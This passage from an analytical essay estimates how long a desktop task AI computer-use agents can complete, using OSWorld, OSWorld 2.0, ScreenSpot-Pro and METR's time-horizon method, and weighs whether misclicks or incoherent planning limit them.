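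This is thin evidence, since it comes from one weak agent in 2024. The slope is also uneven, with little difference between the first two groups and a steep drop to the third. And a slope measured on a weak agent may not hold for a strong one. METR found that slopes were about the same for weak and strong models on its software tasks and on LiveCodeBench, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they were shallower for the best models. Those models did not do much worse on the questions that take experts longest, so METR could not measure their horizons reliably.

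When scores fall very slowly as tasks get longer, the estimated horizon can be absurdly long. On Video-MME, which tests whether models can answer questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. This is weak evidence that the model could follow a 16-hour film, because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it.

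The time a person takes on a screen task may also be an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. A spreadsheet chore may take a person ten minutes because the menus are slow, while an agent types one formula. An agent may fail at another task that takes a person 20 seconds because a pop-up keeps moving. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 44.4% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of those that take more than two hours. Length clearly matters, but many short tasks are hard for other reasons. XLANG Lab concluded that agents' success follows human time less closely than METR had found in software.

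Both results suggest a slope below 0.6, and therefore a horizon longer than 17 minutes, but they don't justify replacing that figure with another. If length explains only part of what makes a task hard, an agent may fail many two-minute tasks and pass many one-hour ones, and a single horizon describes it poorly.

### Checking "two years behind"

We can use the newer scores to test METR's claim that computer use is two years behind software. If it is, the 17-minute estimate for mid-2026 should match the software horizons of mid-2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a software horizon in single-digit minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour by early 2025. Seventeen minutes is between the two, so the delay is between 16 months and two years.

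With a slope of 1, the computer-use horizon is 8 minutes and the delay behind text agents is the full two years. With a tenth of the tasks unsolvable, the horizon is 49 minutes and the delay is about 16 months. A slope of 0.25 gives a horizon of nearly four hours, which text agents reached in late 2025, so the delay is about half a year. METR's two-year figure therefore holds if the slope is what METR assumed or steeper, but the delay is shorter if the slope is shallower.

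The estimated growth rate depends on the slope in the same way. Scores rose from 41.4% in spring 2025 to 83.5% in June 2026. At a slope of 0.6, this means the horizon doubled 3.3 times, or about once every four months. At a slope of 1 it doubled about every seven months, and at 0.25 in less than two months. The best screenshot-only model scored 43.9% on the revised suite in July 2025, and starting from that score instead changes little because it corresponds to a horizon of 117 seconds.

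At these rates, scores could double without closing the gap. By May 2026, software horizons had reached at least 16 hours, at least 57 times the 17-minute computer-use horizon. The ratio was almost the same a year earlier, since both horizons had grown about tenfold. With a slope of 0.25, however, the ratio would have fallen from about 100 to about 4. The scores on short tasks are therefore compatible with either a gap that has hardly changed or one that has nearly closed.

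### The "ten-minute AGI" argument

In spring 2025, before METR published its comparison, Epoch AI used OSWorld to make a broader point about time horizons in its essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The essay starts with the observation that if the best agents could do most tasks that take an hour, ordinary ten-minute jobs such as answering email should already have been automated, but they hadn't been.

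Epoch AI argued mainly that a time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. Its example was OSWorld, where the best AI systems failed more than half of the two-minute tasks. The leader at the time, ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, completed 42.5%, well short of the human score. Horizons can be longer in other domains. Chess programs of the early 1990s might have had horizons of hours or days, although converting chess ratings to human time is speculative. By 2025, models could also find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

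The comparison with OSWorld doesn't require a logistic curve or an assumed slope, so it avoids most of the problems with METR's ratio. It shows that a one-hour horizon on software tasks did not carry over to two-minute desktop tasks, but not how large the difference was.

Epoch AI expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% by the end of 2025, but they took about half a year longer. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of whether models understand how a desktop changes after each action, reports that the leading agents had passed 85% by July 2026.

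The second part of the argument concerns reliability, because a horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. When Epoch AI extended METR's curve for the best agent of early 2025 to a 99% success rate, the agent's horizon fell from one hour to less than a minute. People's success rate in METR's tests also fell, from nearly 100% on four-second tasks to about 50% on one-hour tasks. Epoch AI discounted much of this decline because some participants lacked the expertise and others gave up early, as they were paid in a way that rewarded moving on.

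The same calculation gives a larger drop for computer-use agents. At a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, so 104 seconds becomes 21 seconds and 17 minutes becomes a little over three. The 2025 agent's 99% horizon would be half a second, less time than most people need to click a button. That estimate is unreliable. In its January 2026 note, METR estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. OSWorld has only slightly more tasks than that across all lengths, and a much higher share of them are faulty. The drop from 50% to 80% is better supported, and it means that an agent with a 50% horizon of 17 minutes would fail one in five tasks that take three or four minutes.

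Epoch AI's third reason was that real jobs depend on context that a benchmark supplies in its instructions. The article gave examples of emails its writer had received that an AI could not have dealt with. A reply about a possible job depended on whether he was interested and when he was free. A follow-up about a project depended on an earlier conversation that the AI had not heard. Access to a calendar would solve part of the problem, but for an assistant to know about every conversation, people would have to record much of their working lives.

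OSWorld barely tests this problem, because each task comes with an instruction and the files needed to carry it out. An agent can duplicate two slides without knowing why anyone wants them. Someone deciding which slides to show a client may need only a minute, but they rely on months of dealing with that client.

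## Tasks that take people an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026 as the successor to OSWorld, contains 108 desktop workflows. The median human time is about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. Almost 70% of the workflows take a skilled person more than an hour.

### How OSWorld 2.0 works

XLANG Lab classified a task as long only if its parts depend on one another, which excludes a single repeated action or a series of unrelated small tasks. METR applies a similar rule to software tasks, which makes human times in the two suites easier to compare.

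A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials and manuals, then created the files, accounts and grading scripts. In one task the agent fills in a visa application for an exchange student, and in another it rebuilds a support bracket in a computer-aided design program from an engineering drawing. About two-thirds of the tasks require at least two programs or websites.

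XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Names, dates and amounts agree across them, as they would in one person's real accounts. Unlike in the original OSWorld, emails and chat messages can arrive mid-task and change what the agent has to do, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions. The simulated user is a language model that answers from a fixed set of facts.

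The grader checks the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. AI judges decide about 12% of the total credit, mostly for things a script can't easily check, such as whether an email suits its context. In a September talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, its lead author, Mengqi Yuan, explained that checkpoints carry different weights. Entering a name correctly may earn a little credit, while getting the information the whole task depends on earns much more.

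The suite therefore has two scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of credit it earns. By default, an agent may take up to 500 steps.

Two annotators per task provided the human times, which cover active work at the computer. They were trained in the kind of work they timed, so they were perhaps closer to METR's skilled newcomers than the students who timed the original OSWorld were.

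MyPCBench, another suite from 2026, also sets up the desktop as a particular person's computer, but its tasks are much shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 46 steps per task on MyPCBench and 253 on OSWorld 2.0.

### Filing an expense claim

In one workflow, the user asks the agent to submit a claim for travel costs in a company system called ExpenseFlow. The company's guidelines are already open as a PDF. Before filling in the form, the agent has to find the rules on account codes and on which documents to attach.

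The amounts are spread across receipts and electronic tickets in the user's Gmail account and card charges on the bank's website. An Airbnb receipt shows several dollar figures, and the agent has to work out which one to claim. The form also requires an ID number that the user hasn't supplied. It appears in an earlier claim in ExpenseFlow, so the agent has to think of looking there.

While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes one of the figures. If the agent has already entered the old figure, it has to correct it. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so the agent should ask before submitting the claim.

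Most of the actions are no harder than copying a slide. The task is long because almost every entry depends on something the agent has read elsewhere, and a mistake may not be visible in the finished form. An agent that submits the right amounts but leaves out one document could get most of the partial credit and still fail under the binary score.

### Results at launch

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, both with partial scores of about 49%. The Chinese models MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 each completed 4.6%.

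The two scores differ so much partly because an agent has to pass some 27 checkpoints to complete a task. But if Opus 4.8 had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 55%, it would have completed about one task in ten million. It completed one in five, so its errors must cluster, with many in some workflows and none in others.

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it completed. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task, or just under $200 per completed task. At those prices, a person who takes an hour and a half per task would often be cheaper.

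The step limit lowered some agents' scores more than others'. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Opus 4.7, which took one action per step, scored 4.6%, 13.0% and 13.9% at those limits. Opus 4.8 averaged only 103 steps in its best run because the harness let it batch several actions into one step. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows a similar levelling off for the company's own Navigator n2, with partial scores of 45.5% at 150 steps, 62.0% at 300 and 65.2% at 500. Raising the limit above 500 would probably improve these agents' scores only slightly.

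In XLANG Lab's comparison, completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

### Scores since June 2026

According to Yutori, XLANG Lab had not updated its official leaderboard between 25 June and early September. Most later results come from the developers themselves or from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark and hosts its own leaderboard. These results differ in metric, task version and number of runs.

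Claude Opus 5 leads Snorkel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, finishing 44.3% of workflows (binary completion) with a partial score of 77.7%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, reports a partial score of 72.6%, and OpenAI published no binary result. Epoch AI plots only binary completion, so a reader who moves between charts could easily mistake a change of metric for a large improvement.

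The 77.7% and 72.6% scores also cover different tasks. OpenAI used the offline subset of the August release, the tasks that work without internet access, and reported the best score at any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same subset in the benchmark's own results, 2.4 points behind Astra. OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

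The tracking site Steel.dev lists a partial score of 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, again on the offline subset. Google reported the best of three runs, which slightly favours its model over models scored on a single run or an average.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a binary completion rate of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%, averaged over five runs of the full suite. The tasks came from the August release with later repairs, some of which Anthropic had proposed after finding faults in the setup and grading. Fable 5.1 received zero on any task where its safety filters intervened, which probably lowered its score.

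Repairing the tasks raised Opus 5's partial score from the 70.6% Anthropic had reported earlier to 75.4%, with the same screen resolution, step limit, grading model and number of runs. That gain of almost five points is about twice Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5.

Snorkel's leaderboard has two rows for Opus 5 at maximum effort, 44.3% and 31.4%, with no explanation of the difference. Repairs to the tasks may account for some of it. The higher row also seems to leave out part of the 108-task suite, because its exact score of 44.33% matches 43 completions out of 97 tasks but no whole number out of 108. If the 11 missing tasks counted as failures, the score would be 39.8%, almost the same as the 39.6% that Anthropic measured. About 40% therefore seems a safer estimate for Opus 5 than 44%.

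| Model | Binary | Partial | Source and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel's leaderboard, lower row |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel's leaderboard, higher row |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic, August release with repairs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August release with repairs |
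| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% | Benchmark authors, August offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, August offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, August offline subset, best of three |

The effort setting matters more than any of these differences. Opus 5's two results at the lowest setting on Snorkel's leaderboard are 22.3% and 18.8%, about the same as Opus 4.8 at its highest setting.

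Even so, the rise since June is too large to be explained by differences in settings alone. The lower of Opus 5's two results at maximum effort is one and a half times Opus 4.8's. If Anthropic's figure is right, completion rates roughly doubled within a few months.

In late November, Steel.dev had no OSWorld 2.0 result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both have scores on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI and Snorkel may be using different metrics, since OpenAI had reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, while Snorkel's pass rate for the same model was 34.2%.

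Agents' Last Exam is a poor substitute for OSWorld 2.0. Its agents can use a command line, write code and call other programs, and only 34% of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool. An agent could therefore score well mostly by working in text rather than through a graphical interface.

### From completion rates to horizons

The horizons below are rough estimates calculated from completion rates with METR's formula, not published measurements. The calculations assume that every workflow is 96 minutes long and use METR's usual slope of 0.6.

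Opus 4.8's 20.6% success rate corresponds to odds of 0.26, which puts its horizon 2.2 doublings below 96 minutes, at about 20 minutes. Opus 5's 44.3% gives a horizon of 74 minutes, and the more cautious 39.6% gives 59 minutes. These estimates change little when task lengths are allowed to vary. If short, medium and long tasks typically take 20, 75 and 170 minutes, the 20-minute horizon falls to 17 minutes and the 74-minute horizon falls to 68.

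Low scores make the horizon very uncertain here, as the high scores of 2026 did on the original OSWorld. Opus 4.8's horizon could be anywhere from 2 minutes, if the slope is 0.25, to 38 minutes, if the slope is 1. For a score of 44.3%, the range is only 51 to 82 minutes.

Combining the two suites narrows the range of plausible horizons for Opus 4.8. It completed 83.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% of the long ones in OSWorld 2.0. A single curve through both points has a slope of 0.57 and a horizon of 19 minutes. If a tenth of the short tasks are impossible to pass, the slope is 0.75 and the horizon is 28 minutes. The suites differ in more than task length, so they don't isolate its effect on the slope. Still, the combined results make it very unlikely that the horizon is nearly four hours, which the short tasks alone allowed.

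The short suite, OSWorld-Verified, is no longer much use for tracking progress. Opus 5 scored 83.4% on it, practically the same as Opus 4.8, but completed about twice as many of the long workflows.

Horizons were still far longer on software tasks than on screen tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's software horizon at 16 hours or more, at least 48 times Opus 4.8's 20 minutes on screen tasks. By November, the best models could finish software tasks that take people about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is 32 to 41 times Opus 5's horizon on screen tasks.

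Comparing the screen and software horizons of a single model would be better because it removes differences between developers. METR's November measurements included GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not published Astra's binary completion rate on OSWorld 2.0. Other agents with partial scores of about 73% provide a rough guide. An agent from Simular completed 28% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev, and Claude Fable 5 completed 36% in Anthropic's tests. If Astra's rate is between these, its screen horizon is roughly 33 to 50 minutes, and its software horizon is 48 to 73 times as long.

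These ratios are similar to METR's 2025 figure of 40 to 100 times, which suggests that screen agents have improved about as quickly as text agents but haven't caught up. However, two features of OSWorld 2.0 make the comparison uncertain.

The grading probably makes the screen horizon look too short. An agent fails if it misses even one of 27 checkpoints, whereas METR sets the pass mark on its graded software tasks at roughly human performance. People miss details too, and the students who tried the original OSWorld failed more than a quarter of its much simpler tasks. If a more forgiving pass mark doubled Opus 4.8's completion rate to about 41%, its horizon would rise from 20 to 64 minutes, and the ratio of 16 hours to that horizon would fall from 48 to 15.

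Agents are allowed to write code in OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs. Some of its successes therefore depended little on using the screen, and an agent with only a mouse and keyboard might have a shorter horizon.

### Does human time predict success?

XLANG Lab found that the time a task takes people predicts agents' success less well on these workflows than METR had found in software. It grouped the workflows by how long they take people and by how well five models did on them. It called a task easy for agents if the models' average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for agents.

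That percentage probably represents a single task. The published percentages for the three time groups fit only one division of the 108 workflows: nine under half an hour, 61 between half an hour and two hours, and 38 over two hours. Of the nine short tasks, one was easy for agents, four were medium and four were hard.

Weak models also lowered the average. The five models appear to have included MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which had partial scores of about 22% across the suite. A task that the best agents nearly always finished could still fall below the 70% mark because these two failed it.

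The stronger models' completion rates are better evidence, and they also show that short tasks were harder than a horizon would predict. The same calculation as before gives a horizon of about 11 minutes for GPT-5.5 and about 17 minutes for Opus 4.7. With those horizons, the two models should complete 29% and 38% of 30-minute tasks, but they completed only 20 to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes.

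The formula predicts success rates of about 7% and 11% on tasks of 200 minutes, but the models completed none of them. The discrepancy is smaller than it seems, because if the longest group had 20 tasks, an agent with a 10% chance at each would fail all of them about one time in eight.

The early OSWorld results followed a similar pattern. Short tasks can be hard partly because of moving pop-ups, such as the advertisement on the hotel booking page in one workflow. An agent that works from screenshots may click where the close button was a few seconds earlier.

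OSWorld 2.0 probably contains more of these obstacles than ordinary office work. Each of its workflows includes at least one of ten features that the designers considered difficult for agents, such as contradictory records or a screen that keeps changing. Yuan explained in the *OSWorld 2.0* talk that they also dropped tutorial-based tasks that an agent could do without the tutorial. A 20-minute task in this suite may therefore be much harder for an agent than a typical 20-minute chore, and horizons calculated from the suite may underestimate the length of everyday screen tasks that agents can complete.

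## Seeing the screen and clicking the right place

An agent that works from screenshots has to turn an intention such as "press Save" into a point on the screen, a skill researchers call visual grounding. Text agents hardly need it, because they refer to files and commands by name and usually get an error message if the name is wrong. In its July 2025 comparison, METR suggested only one explanation for the short horizons on screen-based tasks, which was that agents were clicking in the wrong place.

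### From screenshot to click

Many models accept images only up to a certain size, so software often shrinks the screenshot first. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of UGround, a model that specialises in finding things on screens and is limited to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, and the older QwenVL, which is limited to 448 by 448. A 4K monitor is 3,840 pixels wide, so shrinking its screenshot to a width of 1,344 pixels leaves a 24-pixel toolbar icon about 8 pixels wide. At a width of 448 pixels, the icon is less than 3 pixels wide.

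An image encoder then cuts the picture into small squares and converts each into numbers that the language model can process. If the squares are 28 pixels wide, the 8-pixel icon fills less than a tenth of one. Several icons in a dense toolbar may share a square, which makes them hard to tell apart. Small text is also harder to read, so the agent may mistake a 3 for an 8 and enter the wrong amount in a form, even if it clicks in the right places.

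Next, the model has to choose which element to act on. It may need to recognize that a floppy disk means "save", or work out which of three close buttons belongs to the notification bar. In the original OSWorld experiments, Claude 3 Opus mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C.

Finally, the model writes the coordinates as text. Depending on the model, these are pixels on the real screen, pixels in the shrunken image, or positions on a fixed scale such as 0 to 1,000. If the harness is set up for the wrong system, the click will miss even when the model has found the button. Shrinking the image also magnifies small errors. An error of five pixels in a 1,344-pixel-wide image becomes 14 pixels on the 4K monitor, enough for a click aimed at the center of a 24-pixel icon to miss it.

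Xie and colleagues may have run into this problem with OSWorld. They gave GPT-4V shrunken screenshots but expected coordinates for the full-size screen, and the model did better the less they shrank the image. They suspected that this mismatch partly explained the weaker results on smaller images.

### The 75% finding

The main evidence for misclicking comes from the same 2024 paper. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents and found that inaccurate clicks were the most common error, occurring in more than 75% of the runs. The agents' code comments often described the right steps, so the researchers concluded that the agents planned well but carried out their plans poorly.

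A single misclick could ruin a run. One agent was looking for women's Nike jerseys over $60 and meant to click a product category image, but it hit the favorites button and couldn't navigate back. Other agents missed a button, adjusted their aim and missed again until they ran out of steps.

METR summarized the finding as 75% of failures being "due to" inaccurate clicks, but the original wording, quoted in METR's footnote, was only that the failed runs contained them. A run can contain a misclick and fail for another reason. An agent that misses 10% of its clicks has a 79% chance of missing at least once in 15 clicks, and it could correct every miss and still fail because it misunderstood the task. Lost agents also tend to keep clicking until they reach the step limit, which gives them more chances to miss. Judging how much harm misclicks do also requires knowing how often they occur in successful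 runs.

Misclicks can also be a symptom of another problem. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to reduce the brightness of a photo in the image editor GIMP. It opened the Colors menu, assumed the entries were 28 pixels apart, and clicked where it expected the brightness setting to be. It opened the wrong dialog, cancelled it and guessed again, opening Shadows-Highlights, Exposure, Color Balance and Color Temperature in turn. Its code calculated the center of the Colors menu from exact measurements, so it was evidently using a text description of the screen and guessing only where the entries were. Xie and colleagues attributed the failure to the agent's lack of knowledge about GIMP, although all of those clicks landed in the wrong place.

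A better test is to give agents the positions of on-screen elements and see how many failures disappear. Adding the accessibility tree to their screenshots does roughly this. On OSWorld, it raised GPT-4V's score from 5.26% to 12.17% and GPT-4o's from 5.03% to 11.21%, but both agents still failed nearly nine tasks in ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't improve. Trees are long and often incomplete, so perfect clicking might have helped more. Still, if misclicks had caused 75% of the failures and those tasks had no other obstacles, fixing them would have raised a score of 5% to about 76%.

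### Testing clicks alone

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding separately from the rest of an agent's work. Li and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience in programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to take screenshots as they worked, draw a box around an element in each screenshot, and write an instruction for it. A model passes if the point it gives is inside the box. The test has 1,581 instructions, and the average target covers 0.07% of the image, equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a 4K screen.

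The best model at launch, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets, while GPT-4o hit 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B hit 28.1% of elements with text labels but only 4.0% of bare icons. Professional programs have many icons with specialised meanings, and these icons rarely appear in the web data used to train most of these models.

Image size was a large part of the problem. When OS-Atlas-7B looked again at a 1,024-pixel crop around its first guess, its accuracy rose to 40.2%. With a 512-pixel crop it reached only 25.1%, probably because the crop cut off too much of the surroundings. The best method, at 48.1%, used GPT-4o to suggest where to look and OS-Atlas-7B to find the exact point. For the instruction "delete file or folder", this method found the open file window, then the bar of buttons at the top, then the delete button. GPT-4o almost never located the target on its own, but it could predict roughly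 where a delete button would be.

Very small targets on very large screens are unusual in everyday computer use, and some researchers thought ScreenSpot-Pro made grounding look artificially hard. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an alternative called OSWorld-G. Its 564 examples come from screenshots that agents received during OSWorld tasks, at ordinary resolutions. They range from simple tasks, such as finding a button by its label, to ones that require precision, such as placing the cursor between the word "person" and the number "1".

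ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL had the highest score in that paper, 62.9%. It passed 73.9% of the examples that involve matching text but only 47.0% of those that require fine control. In another 54 examples, the element the instruction refers to isn't on the screen, and the model should refuse to click. Most models almost never refused. An agent that doesn't refuse will click on something even when it has the wrong window open, and has to discover the mistake later.

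Some apparent aiming errors come from missing knowledge. The researchers rewrote the OSWorld-G instructions so that a person who had barely used a computer could follow them. For example, they changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to an instruction to click the funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Models generally scored higher with the new wording, although the targets were the same size.

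### Training models to click

Grounding improved quickly because training examples are easy to make. When a program draws a screen from code, the position of every button is available from the code. Xie, Deng and colleagues used this to build Jedi, a set of 4 million examples. They extracted icons from software files and websites, rendered web components such as sliders from code, and exported page designs that included the position of every element. Language models wrote many of the descriptions and instructions.

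The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, on Jedi for about 30 hours using 64 graphics processors. Its score rose from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G and from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. But the model refused only 7.4% of the impossible requests, even though the training data included more than 2.6 million mismatched instructions and screenshots.

*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained a model to zoom in step by step, using reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and gets a reward for good results. The model reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro with 18,500 training examples, far fewer than the 10 million or so that UGround used.

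By September 2026, ScreenSpot-Pro was close to solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, up from about 19% for the best model when the benchmark launched. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. Progress on OSWorld-G is harder to follow because most labs don't report it. The best score listed on Wizwand is 72.7%, by Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct, but that score may come from the easier, rewritten instructions.

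Small differences between labs' scores mean little. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a guide by the developers of the grounding model MAI-UI, says that labs rarely disclose the image resolution, the coordinate system, or whether the model could zoom in. In the original ScreenSpot-Pro experiments, zooming alone more than doubled a model's score.

### What better clicking did for whole tasks

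The Jedi paper also reports the experiment that the 75% finding lacked. GPT-4o remained the planner and described each action in words, but the Jedi model decided where to click. GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of OSWorld's tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter Jedi model, it completed 22.7% with a limit of 15 steps and 27.0% with a limit of 100.

METR's formula converts these scores to rough horizons. If every OSWorld task takes people 155 seconds and the slope is 0.6, GPT-4o's horizon rises from about 5 seconds to 38 seconds at the 15-step limit, a factor of seven. Both scores are far below 50%, so this factor depends heavily on the slope. It is about 3 at a slope of 1 and about 20 at a slope of 0.4.

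GPT-4o's software horizon was in single-digit minutes. If it was five minutes, the gap between its software and screen horizons shrank from nearly 60-fold to 8-fold when the Jedi model did the clicking. Better grounding might have closed more of the gap, since Jedi still failed almost half of OSWorld-G. But GPT-4o was unusually bad at clicking, so the same swap would probably have helped a specialised screen agent less.

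An agent that is better at locating items on the screen does not always complete more tasks. Of two specialised agents from early 2025, ByteDance's UI-TARS-72B did better than OpenAI's Operator on both grounding tests but completed fewer tasks.

| Agent | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | OSWorld with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | 38.1% | 57.1% | 22.7% |
| Operator | 36.6% | 40.6% | 32.6% |
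| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 39.5% (Jedi-7B) | 54.1% (Jedi-7B) | 25.0% |

Operator's grounding scores may be too low if the testers used a prompt or coordinate system that didn't suit it. Even so, its lead on OSWorld must have come from something other than more accurate clicks, such as better planning or recovery from mistakes.

### Vision or coherence

*Cross-domain time horizon*, a 2025 post by Thomas Kwa with early results from METR's comparison, reported that horizons on OSWorld were about 100 times shorter than in other domains. Models did well at answering questions about long videos, so Kwa, a lead author on METR's horizon paper, guessed that they could absorb a lot of information but were "bad at acting coherently", a problem separate from clicking. Most jobs require a long series of sensible actions, so this weakness might also explain why AI couldn't yet do the average one-hour task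 at work.

One commenter disagreed, guessing that models struggled on OSWorld mostly because of poor vision and mouse control. On this view, many real one-hour tasks are hard for AI because they involve looking at things or using software without a text interface, and models would do pretty well on the rest.

The Jedi experiment supports the commenter, because the score more than quadrupled while the planner's ability to act coherently stayed the same. Software tasks are also evidence against Kwa's guess. Agents that complete programming tasks of an hour or more have to read files, make changes, run tests and correct their own mistakes, often over many steps, so a general inability to act coherently would have shortened their software horizons too.

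The WebArena results are evidence against the commenter's view. The benchmark's first GPT-4 agent worked from text, so it didn't need to see anything or aim a mouse, but it still completed only 14.41% of the tasks. With METR's usual slope, that gives a horizon of 14 seconds if the tasks take people 110 seconds, or under 5 seconds if they take 35. A software horizon of five minutes would be at least 20 times as long. METR also acknowledged that misclicks might not explain the poor results on WebArena.

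This doesn't show that Kwa was right, because agents can fail on websites for reasons that have little to do with vision or coherence. For example, GPT-4 often gave up on tasks that could be done. That is a single misjudgment, which a model could make on its first step.

OSWorld offers some evidence that window layout causes trouble even when an agent doesn't have to aim precisely. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did well when its screenshots had numbered boxes drawn around the elements, which let it pick a box instead of estimating a position. When the researchers moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with unrelated programs, its success rate fell from about 51% to as low as 15%. The agent could often switch windows but failed to maximize the one it needed, which better aim alone would not have taught it to do.

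Vision and clicking probably explain about half of the 2025 gap, measured in doublings. In the Jedi experiment, better clicking removed about three of the six doublings between GPT-4o's screen and software horizons. The same reduction would shrink METR's gap of 40 to 100 times to between 6 and 14 times. This estimate rests mainly on one planner and an assumed slope, so the share could plausibly be a third or two-thirds. WebArena makes it unlikely that vision explains nearly all of the gap.

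### Where clicks still go wrong

OSWorld-Pro, which grades agents subgoal by subgoal, gives the most detailed picture of clicking in 2026. Human annotators for Dong's team at Nvidia spent more than 5,000 hours labelling agents' steps. The team used these labels to check the AI judge that decided whether each step made progress toward a subgoal. An agent completes a task only if it achieves every feasible subgoal.

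Claude Opus 5 completed slightly fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.8. Scores are lower than on OSWorld partly because these tasks involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and because 79 of the 305 run on unfamiliar versions of Linux or its desktop.

| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and moves that made progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
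| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 57.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

These figures don't give the share of clicks that missed, because an accurate click on the wrong menu also makes no progress. Opus 5's miss rate is therefore probably well below 11%. The AI judge was also less reliable at judging progress than at judging whether a subgoal was complete. Even so, the models clearly differed in that MiniMax M3 often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window, while the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely did.

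Among models that click well, small differences in clicking explain little of the difference in task completion. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B made progress with 83 to 85% of their clicks, but completed 74%, 59% and 32% of the tasks, respectively. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions without making any progress, and more accurate clicking would not have helped.

Missed clicks also do less harm than they did in 2024. An agent that missed 7% of its clicks would make 50 in a row without a miss only 3% of the time, yet the best agents complete about 40% of OSWorld 2.0's workflows, which often take more than 100 steps. Most buttons must be easier to hit than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, or agents must notice most of their misses and try again. According to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified without an accessibility tree or a separate coding tool.

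Dragging is still less reliable than clicking for every model in the table, perhaps because the agent has to get two points right instead of one. The way a harness presents the screen also still has a large effect on success, according to *ComponentBench* (2026), which tested agents on 97 types of web component with four ways of observing the page.

Reading errors can be harder for an agent to notice than missed clicks. After a missed click, the next screenshot often shows that the expected window hasn't opened. If an agent misreads a receipt and enters $86 instead of $36, the form still looks normal.

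## Clicking compared with writing code

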